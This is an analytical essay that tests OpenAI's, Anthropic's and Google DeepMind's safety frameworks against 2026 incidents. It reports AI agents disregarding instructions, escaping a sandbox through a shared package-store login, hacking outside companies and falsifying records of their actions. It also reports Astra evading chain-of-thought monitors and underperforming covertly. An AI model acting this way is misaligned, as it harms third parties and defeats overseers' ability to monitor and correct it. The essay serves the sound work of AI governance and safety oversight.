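Both alignment claims use the word "consistently", so the breach contradicts them even though a few agents refused, one of them writing "clearly unethical. We won't." Most agents joined in and ignored the instruction to use only their assigned flaw. The framework also lists "trying to escape a container" as evidence against instruction alignment.

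Oversight failed partly because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. But the framework also covers whether people act on a monitor's alerts before significant harm occurs. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, a decision that better monitors would not have corrected.

The architecture claim failed even though OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The framework lists limits on internet access and credentials among the measures that could support this claim, but the agents had a shared login to a store that could itself reach the internet. The framework also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of the real controls. If it succeeds, the developer has a warning before the real controls fail. The events of May and June gave OpenAI a similar warning, but it came from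 the failure of the real controls.

Given how OpenAI had set up the July tests, it could not have relied on any of the five claims, because the agents acted alone, disregarded their instructions, escaped their sandbox and went unstopped for days. A defender of OpenAI could object that the claims concern severe harm as the framework defines it, and that the breach came nowhere near this. Even so, OpenAI would have to point to some other barrier to argue that a catastrophe would have been prevented.

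In 2025, Stein-Perlman criticised this part of the framework on ailabwatch because OpenAI could rely on an unspecified subset of the claims and had not said how certain it needed to be of any of them. He was most worried about the two alignment claims, because a model that misbehaves only rarely may never do so in a test. The July agents misbehaved often and reasoned about it openly, so their misbehaviour was easier to detect than the kind he feared.

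### What the production setup changes

OpenAI argues that its released products are much safer than the July tests. After the breach, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions) and supporting software, and that it drops similarly with Codex's. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, which checks agents' actions, on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

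These results give the most support to instruction alignment and oversight. If standing instructions make a model much less likely to attack other systems, it is following those instructions most of the time, and the auto-review result suggests that OpenAI could catch many of the exceptions. The results give little support to value alignment, which requires good conduct "without any instructions". They are not evidence that the model lacks autonomous capability, because a model can be able to attack other systems without doing so.

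An agent's architecture depends on the product. The cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container with network access off by default, according to OpenAI, but users can turn it on. A company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model may also use different instructions and weaker isolation, so the ChatGPT result may not apply to that agent.

A hundredfold reduction can still leave a serious risk, depending on the original rate and the number of agents. Suppose half of all agents attacked outside systems in the unprotected setting. After a hundredfold reduction, one in 200 would still do so, or about 100 in a run of 20,000. Even a few could matter, because agents can share what they find, as they did in July. Judging the risk therefore also requires knowing how often the protected agents still attack and whether they can communicate with one another.

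## Working out what a crossed threshold obliges a developer to do: the Astra case

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so its release in September 2026 shows how the company interprets the strictest duties in its framework. OpenAI made the model generally available 27 days after first warning the public about it. During that time, it paused some of its work, continued the rest and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

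### From test results to a decision

The procedure begins with automated evaluations. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then decide whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive, a slower investigation by experts.

If the model crossed the threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to specific safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. OpenAI is supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible"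 while still reducing the risk.

The final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject the group's advice, accept any remaining risk, or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but the framework does not require it to approve a release beforehand. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Outside experts may test a model or comment on the evidence, but they have no vote.

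### Astra from first warning to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and advice from experts. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

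OpenAI had already paused other work because of the Hugging Face breach. According to its update of 18 August, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each project separately. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, for two weeks. At the time of the update, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

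In its account of 1 September, OpenAI says that the two-week pause followed the breach and covered some of Astra's training. The pause was not a consequence of the Critical finding. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but a two-week pause that began when it discovered the breach, around 20 July, would have ended before 7 August. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when it designated Astra Critical four days later.

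The August finding did lead OpenAI to extend its monitoring, which from 7 August covered every use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests. OpenAI says that small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

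#### The evidence for Critical

The most direct evidence was Astra's working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. Benchmarks also compared Astra with Sol. Astra's training data might have included older flaws, so OpenAI built a test from flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, that became public only after that data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 39% on this test and Sol 5.5%. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test.

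OpenAI also reran ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking in July. This time the environment stayed offline throughout, and a second AI agent checked that each exploit used the assigned flaw, so an agent could no longer pass by stealing a flag. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks and Sol 30.3%.

The OpenAI system card does not appear to give a pre-set score for Critical cybersecurity, although the procedure is supposed to start with such scores. It does give them for biology. On one virology test, the pre-set score is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 56%. For cybersecurity, OpenAI relied on its judgement of the evidence as a whole, which the framework permits, so outsiders cannot use Astra's results to work out where the Critical threshold lies or whether IM1 would have crossed it.

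#### The safeguards and the terms of release

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking systems without being asked. To counter misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers higher risk.

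OpenAI relied on better alignment and on monitoring to guard against unauthorised action. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and complete a period of restricted use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers. If the monitor detects a possible violation, it can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed it. For developers who connect to the model directly, it stops the task.

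Monitoring is the weakest part of this case, because Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. OpenAI told both models to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities in Astra that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does.

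Astra also tends to hide what it is doing without being asked to. In a honeypot test, OpenAI told the model to attack, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI just mentioned the monitor to Astra, the monitor caught substantially fewer, though one that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This is a problem for the threshold procedure as well as the safeguards, because a model that can hide its abilities could be judged to be below a capability threshold it has crossed.

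OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. A limited set of organisations received it first, and OpenAI promised developers and paying ChatGPT users access within days. The released version would review code for security flaws and help fix them, but refuse more advanced work such as building a sample exploit. OpenAI planned to loosen those limits in the following weeks for defenders in its Daybreak programme.

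### What "halt further development" requires

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework says to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The sentence doesn't make clear how much work has to stop, what has to be in place before it resumes, or who decides when that condition is met.

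#### What ends a halt

Two provisions together require OpenAI to set a standard for its safeguards and then meet it. Read literally, the first only requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, so it could end a halt by writing a document. The second requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, so the protections have to exist and work.

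But the framework does not define the Critical standard. Its detailed lists of safeguards and security controls are for High. OpenAI therefore has to write the Critical standard when it needs it and then judge whether it has met it, which makes the condition for ending a halt nearly circular. An outsider can check that OpenAI followed the procedure without knowing how much protection was required.

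The refusal rate, for example, rose from Sol's 59% to 91.5%, but OpenAI's announcement of 1 September does not give a minimum acceptable rate. That minimum would depend on how many attempts an attacker can make and what the other safeguards catch. Without it, readers can't tell whether the improvement was sufficient.

The 2023 framework's condition was firmer on paper, because OpenAI had to repeat the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place and get a score below Critical. OpenAI later called this way of measuring safeguards "flawed", which was fair, because a model may refuse during a test and still give way to a determined attacker. The 2025 framework dropped the method without publishing another measurement to replace it.

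#### Who certifies that it is over

The framework does not designate anyone to certify the end of a halt. Under the ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The OpenAI system card confirms that an internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation on Astra and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The public received a summary that omitted details that might help attackers.

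Keeping those details private is reasonable, but OpenAI could have let an outside body read the full report and state whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Irregular and the UK institute did useful tests on parts of the system, but neither certified that the safeguards as a whole met a Critical standard.

#### Whether partial pauses were enough

The answer depends partly on when the duty began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, the halt lasted no time, because OpenAI announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework may have worked as intended, since it requires OpenAI to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The framework also gives the company a reason to delay a designation until the safeguards are ready.

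If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI was obliged to halt development of the model. OpenAI had set a precedent for that reading by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule High out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. For a Critical model, however, the framework's text requires a halt rather than a slowdown.

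OpenAI's best defence is that it set out stricter controls on 7 August and let only the work that met them continue. A complete stop would have prevented the tests and alignment research it needed to design the safeguards. And "further development" could reasonably mean making a model more capable, as opposed to studying it.

This defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI was still working out the standard after 7 August. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. According to its September account, it held back its larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security, but continued smaller-scale work. If OpenAI did not yet have a complete Critical standard, the clause, read literally, required it to stop the smaller training runs too. The partial pauses served the clause's purpose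 fairly well, because they stopped the riskiest work first. They satisfied its wording only if the duty began in September or if the controls of 7 August already counted as the standard.

OpenAI departed more plainly from another passage. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It then designated Astra Critical and released it under the old text. OpenAI had not promised an update, but that was the obvious place to define the Critical standard before the company had a model ready to release.

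### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Almost a year before Astra, a group of academics concluded that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any particular measure to reduce risk. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for its users, to assess whether the framework allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses each action. It is possible to get around all of these except demands and refusals.

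The researchers found that the framework requests safety measures but does not require any. It requests tests in three areas, which cover only a few of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT. It also requests recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from the board, but it bars the group from blocking a decision by leadership. The researchers concluded that the CEO could deploy models with dangerous capabilities against the group's advice.

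Some of the argument goes too far. Coggins and colleagues write that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of any written policy, including a strict one. They also say that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" capability, because OpenAI removed that level from the text. But that level triggered no safeguards, so removing it is closer to permitting release than encouraging it. Their claim that the CEO jointly leads the board's safety committee relies on a 2024 announcement, and the committee's membership may have changed since then.

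The point about leadership is much stronger because it follows directly from the framework's rules on decisions. The board can reverse the CEO, but the framework has no rule for when it must. Even a clear standard in the halt clause would therefore bind OpenAI only as far as its leadership and board chose to apply it.

The Astra case fits this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the framework is worthless. OpenAI delayed training, spent heavily on monitoring and restricted what the released model would do. The framework's text did not guarantee any of these measures in that form, so the company might have done less and still claimed to comply. But the framework did give staff an agreed reason to slow down a valuable product. An outsider can therefore infer from a Critical designation that OpenAI should be taking strong precautions, but not which ones.

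#### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements because of what another company does. The clause applies if a rival develops or releases a model at High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, provided that:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
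- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that one company's caution reduces risk less once the same dangerous capability is available elsewhere. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to attack a power grid, strict limits on OpenAI's model may mostly inconvenience the grid's defenders.

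The weakness is that several developers could reason this way at once, each treating the others' releases as part of the existing risk. A developer may also need to do very little to be more protective than a careless rival. The clause's protection therefore depends mainly on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. Coggins and colleagues see the clause as support for the view that developers will race to the bottom on safety unless governments regulate them. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly is a real restraint, because it would at least alert regulators and customers.

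OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. If it ever invokes the clause for a Critical model, it will have to explain whether the clause can shorten a halt. The words "level of safeguards" are broad enough to cover a shorter halt, but the framework does not say that they do.

### Astra and IM1 compared

OpenAI designated Astra because of test results. It responded to the breach by shutting down IM1, but did not publish a capability level. The table compares the two cases.

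| | Astra | IM1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for action | Results of capability tests | The Hugging Face breach |
| Published capability level | Critical in cybersecurity | None |
| Effect on the model | Partial pauses and stronger safeguards, then release | End of all training and use, with its weights in quarantine |
| Main public evidence | A system card with test results | Accounts of the incident, with no capability assessment |

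OpenAI treated IM1 more strictly than Astra, even though it never assigned IM1 a level. This was partly because OpenAI had never planned to sell IM1 and so lost little by giving it up, whereas Astra was its next major product. IM1 had also attacked another company, while Astra left the honeypots alone when OpenAI tested it on the hardest ExploitGym tasks.

The breach affected other models as well. It led to the two-week training pause, tighter isolation of research systems and wider monitoring, all before or alongside the finding about Astra. OpenAI was therefore willing to stop work because of what a model had done, but its framework did not require this, so the company decided how far to go. Anyone assessing a similar incident should look separately at what a developer shut down and what level it announced, because neither reliably indicates the other.

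### Safety cases and staged safeguards

Since Astra's release, OpenAI has moved towards requiring evidence of safety earlier, while a model is still in training. OpenAI hopes the documentation it proposed in September for frontier training runs will eventually amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

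A safety case would address part of the problem with the halt clause, because OpenAI would have to write down why a training run was safe and what evidence showed it. Critics could then challenge a specific step in the argument. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warns that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are elsewhere, since each new level of capability brings complications that nobody fully anticipates. Someone must also have the power to reject a safety case, and so far the proposal does not appear to give anyone outside the company that power.

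OpenAI has meanwhile changed where it trains and tests its models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments and how the company used its strongest models to search for ways out of them. The models found some, including new paths to the internet. Searching for a sandbox's weaknesses deliberately is better than learning of them as in July, when agents found them while they were supposed to be taking a different test.

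OpenAI set out staged safeguards in November, and two details bear directly on the breach. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

The automatic stop is the more important change because it halts the work before people investigate. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and decided to let the agents continue, so an automatic stop would have made a difference, but a faster way to carry out an order to stop would not. The automatic stop also applies during research, when the breach occurred, regardless of whether the model is High or Critical.

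OpenAI now wants other developers to accept similar limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the statement by Altman and Brockman, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further. OpenAI says that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company acting alone can lose ground to rivals. Common rules would reduce that disadvantage and weaken the case for using the rival-developer clause.

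The company wants the first shared check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed an exact threshold or a way to pass. Astra is an obvious test case because OpenAI released it after finding that it was harder to monitor than Sol. Depending on how strict the check was, it might have kept Astra in development or allowed its release.

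## Applying the same test to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

The shared checks that OpenAI proposed in November would have to work alongside frameworks that differ considerably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. The developers do not all track the same risks, so a breach that starts a long dispute at one company could fall outside another's thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a provision for models that act against the people running them. If the July breach had happened at either company, that provision could have led to a risk assessment but would not have required a halt.

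### Anthropic's misalignment threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the day OpenAI's agents set up their second message board, and appears to be the latest version. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for misaligned AI systems, but none for cyberattacks. The argument over whether OpenAI's agents had reached Critical in cybersecurity therefore could not have arisen under Anthropic's policy.

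The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these features must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global ...". Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge its safety.

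This threshold combines a capability with a description of how the company uses the system. It concerns what a system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so it does not depend on propensity. Propensity matters at the next step, when the developer has to argue that the system is safe.

IM1 fits only part of the definition. Its agents pursued a goal for days without direction and tried to falsify records of their own actions, which is at least moderate subterfuge. But OpenAI did not rely heavily on IM1, which only a small number of staff used for research, and had given it little access to sensitive assets. In the later attack on OpenAI's network, agents took administrator access to a research cluster. Anthropic's wording doesn't specify whether access that a model takes for itself counts. Such access probably should count, because a model that can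 break into a training cluster may be as able to tamper with its successors as one that was given access.

IM1 would therefore be a borderline case. An AI company's everyday coding agents fit the definition better than an experimental model in a test does, even if the experimental model behaves much worse.

#### Earlier thresholds for autonomy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold more relevant to the breach. It called for stronger safeguards if a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to survive and spread without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first described, did not require its next set of safeguards. OpenAI made a similar change six months later, when it moved replication to its Research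 Categories.

Anthropic then tied its main misalignment requirement to AI research. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company had to write a case identifying the model's misalignment risks and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Five days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without a misalignment report, saying that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Neither company could measure the ability in question well, but Anthropic's promise required a report despite the uncertainty.

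#### The threshold for automated research

The current policy also has a threshold for AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

A break-in provides almost no evidence about whether a model has reached this threshold, as with OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds. The threshold still matters because Anthropic's firmest promises to delay development apply only to models that have crossed it.

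### What Anthropic would have had to do

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the developer of a system at the misalignment threshold make "a strong argument" that the system will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It does commit to publishing Risk Reports that describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk.

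Anthropic justifies the separation by arguing that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The same concern led OpenAI to write its clause on rival developers, but it shapes the whole of Anthropic's policy.

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's released models and any internally deployed model that Anthropic has determined poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those in an earlier report. An experimental model in a capability test might not count as internally deployed, so IM1's status would have been uncertain under Anthropic's policy too. But Anthropic has shown some willingness to report on such models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the company's August report, which covered an exploratory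 model that staff already used heavily but that Anthropic had no plans to release. OpenAI has published no comparable assessment of IM1.

Anthropic's reporting timetable is slow for an emergency. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August covered models as of 15 July. If a breach had happened on 16 July, the first report required to cover it might not have appeared until February 2027. A separate rule requires an analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start from that determination, Anthropic could take two months to reach it and still meet the deadline.

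A more useful rule requires Anthropic to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or disclose any noteworthy departure from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes both sandboxing and automated monitoring during training and evaluations. If Anthropic then ran a large hacking test without monitoring, as OpenAI did in July, it would have to disclose the change. The disclosure would usually come in the next report, too late to protect anyone from that test.

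#### When Anthropic would have to pause

A breach would not by itself require Anthropic to stop work. Its policy commits it to a delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic must delay until its own are as good.

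IM1's hacking would have triggered neither promise. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to its leadership. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The trust can order an outside review of a report even when the policy does not require one. After a breach, this would be one of the few ways for someone outside management to get an independent opinion.

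### How much Anthropic's low risk rating depends on weak models

Anthropic's risk update on its model Mythos Preview rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its August 2026 report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason and was not slowing development broadly.

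Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that any severe misalignment it has failed to find is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour broadly. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong.

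METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

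The policy allows this kind of safety case. Anthropic writes that the argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and that it will need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But a rating that depends on the models' limited capabilities does not last, because the company is trying to make them more capable. If the argument relied more on alignment or monitoring, a more capable model would not undermine it so quickly.

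A breach like July's would weaken some of the eight claims more than others. In July, the agents broke into a real company, and OpenAI did not notice for eight days. A similar breach would make it much harder to maintain that known misalignment does little harm and that safeguards would probably contain it. It would weaken the claim about covert capabilities less, because the July agents did not disguise their reasoning.

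Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change while Anthropic reviewed the text.

METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the section on automated research. Anthropic shared extensive private data and kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold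 even when they have access to private data and don't have to interpret a messy incident.

### How Anthropic assessed its own incidents

Anthropic's models have also entered other organisations' systems, which gives some evidence of how the company applies its policy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. One outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

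Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The wider search suggests that such serious incidents were rare, but the January case went unnoticed for about seven months, which supports METR's doubts about the company's monitoring.

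These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the OpenAI breach. The Claude models did not have to break out of anything, and a model that attacks a real server after being told that everything is simulated may have believed it. By contrast, many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

A fifth incident is harder to explain as a configuration mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (about one in five), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is a rough measure of the model's propensity to do so in one setting, with its usual cyber safeguards switched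 off, but Anthropic's policy has no limit to compare it with.

Anthropic published both studies as alignment assessments, so they mainly address what the incidents show about the models' tendencies. Anthropic took events into account under its policy within weeks, through the Risk Report, where cybersecurity incidents contributed to the rating's rise from "very low" to "low". But that change has no fixed consequence, because the policy does not specify a rating at which Anthropic must add a safeguard or stop a test.

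### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The latest appears to be version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It has "Critical Capability Levels" for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and it introduced lower thresholds, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for significant harm. The Tracked Capability Level for Stealth and Situational Awareness fits the breach best.

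A model reaches this level when its "instrumental reasoning" gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Instrumental reasoning is the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

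Earlier versions of Google DeepMind's framework treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area with two levels of instrumental reasoning. The second covered models that might undermine control even while automated monitors read their chain of thought. In September 2025 the company extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and kept a single, lower level for stealth. The higher thresholds in the merged area concern how much a model speeds up or automates research, so Google DeepMind no longer has a Critical Capability Level for stealth itself.

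#### The breach against the stealth level

The July agents would probably have reached this level. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and found that an internal package store could reach the internet, so they could discover and use details of their setting. They also got around network controls, and the definition requires defeating only "basic" oversight. Most importantly, the burden of proof is on the developer, and after agents had left their sandbox twice and taken over machines at another company, it would have been very hard to rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

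The agents had undermined human control for more than a week by the time staff shut them down. A defender of a narrower reading could point out that the agents' success depended on weak isolation, and that the shutdown came within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Those facts are a reason to think the agents had not escaped human control for good, but they do not rule out that the agents could undermine it.

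The level is also easy to reach because it is vague. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and objects that the company does not explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer considers this level arguably the most important of the new ones to get right. The vagueness favours caution here because a company that is unsure has to treat the model as being at the level, although the company itself decides how sure it is.

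#### What Google DeepMind would have had to do

When a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from dangerous uses inside the company. If internal use carries an unacceptable risk, it must add safeguards. The company gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example, which the July tests lacked.

Google DeepMind must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or begins a "high-risk internal deployment", but not before it develops the model further. A capability test may not count as a deployment, a doubt that also arises under OpenAI's framework. If it does not, the company could have run the July tests without first completing the assessment.

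Unusually, the framework gives events a formal role. When the company judges whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider the model's propensities and the "historical incidence" and severity of related events. If models at a given level have often misbehaved, the safeguards must be stronger, so a breach would count against a model even if its test scores stayed the same. This applies only after the model has reached a level. An event can therefore raise the standard for safeguards but cannot by itself trigger the requirement for them.

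The agents' hacking would also have been relevant to the Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. The level concerns misuse by people, but agents that find zero-days on their own could also help a criminal find them. Google DeepMind says that expert assessments, as well as test results, can be signs that a model should be examined more closely, and the breach would have been a strong sign.

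If a model reached the cyber level, the company would have to protect its weights to a standard designed for insider threats and well-resourced non-state groups, unless it judged other protection adequate. It would need safeguards against misuse only before an external release. IM1 was never going to be released, so the misuse rules would not have affected it, and protecting the weights would not have kept the agents inside their sandbox.

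#### The Gemini incident

Google DeepMind had a similar incident in May 2026, a month after it published version 3.1. Gemini models reached the open internet and broke into three companies' servers during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, the laboratory that later tested Astra for OpenAI. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes this to an apparent configuration mistake and notes that Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incident in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised the company in its headline for keeping quiet for months.

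Google does not appear to have published an assessment of the incident against its framework. If the models reached the internet through someone else's mistake, the incident provides little evidence about stealth. It does provide evidence about hacking ability, and it is the kind of related event that the framework allows the company to consider. A published assessment would have clarified how Google DeepMind applies its loosely defined level.

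OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported models breaking into real systems during hacking tests. METR's president discussed the OpenAI breach alongside wider patterns in the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke through their isolation themselves, whereas configuration mistakes connected Claude and Gemini to the internet, and the UK institute had left internet access on. A threshold for escaping a sandbox would therefore have covered only the OpenAI breach, while a rule against entering other people's systems without permission would have covered all of these break-ins.

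### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other large developers have their own frameworks. The provisions described here date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since, so anyone judging a newer incident would need to check the current text.

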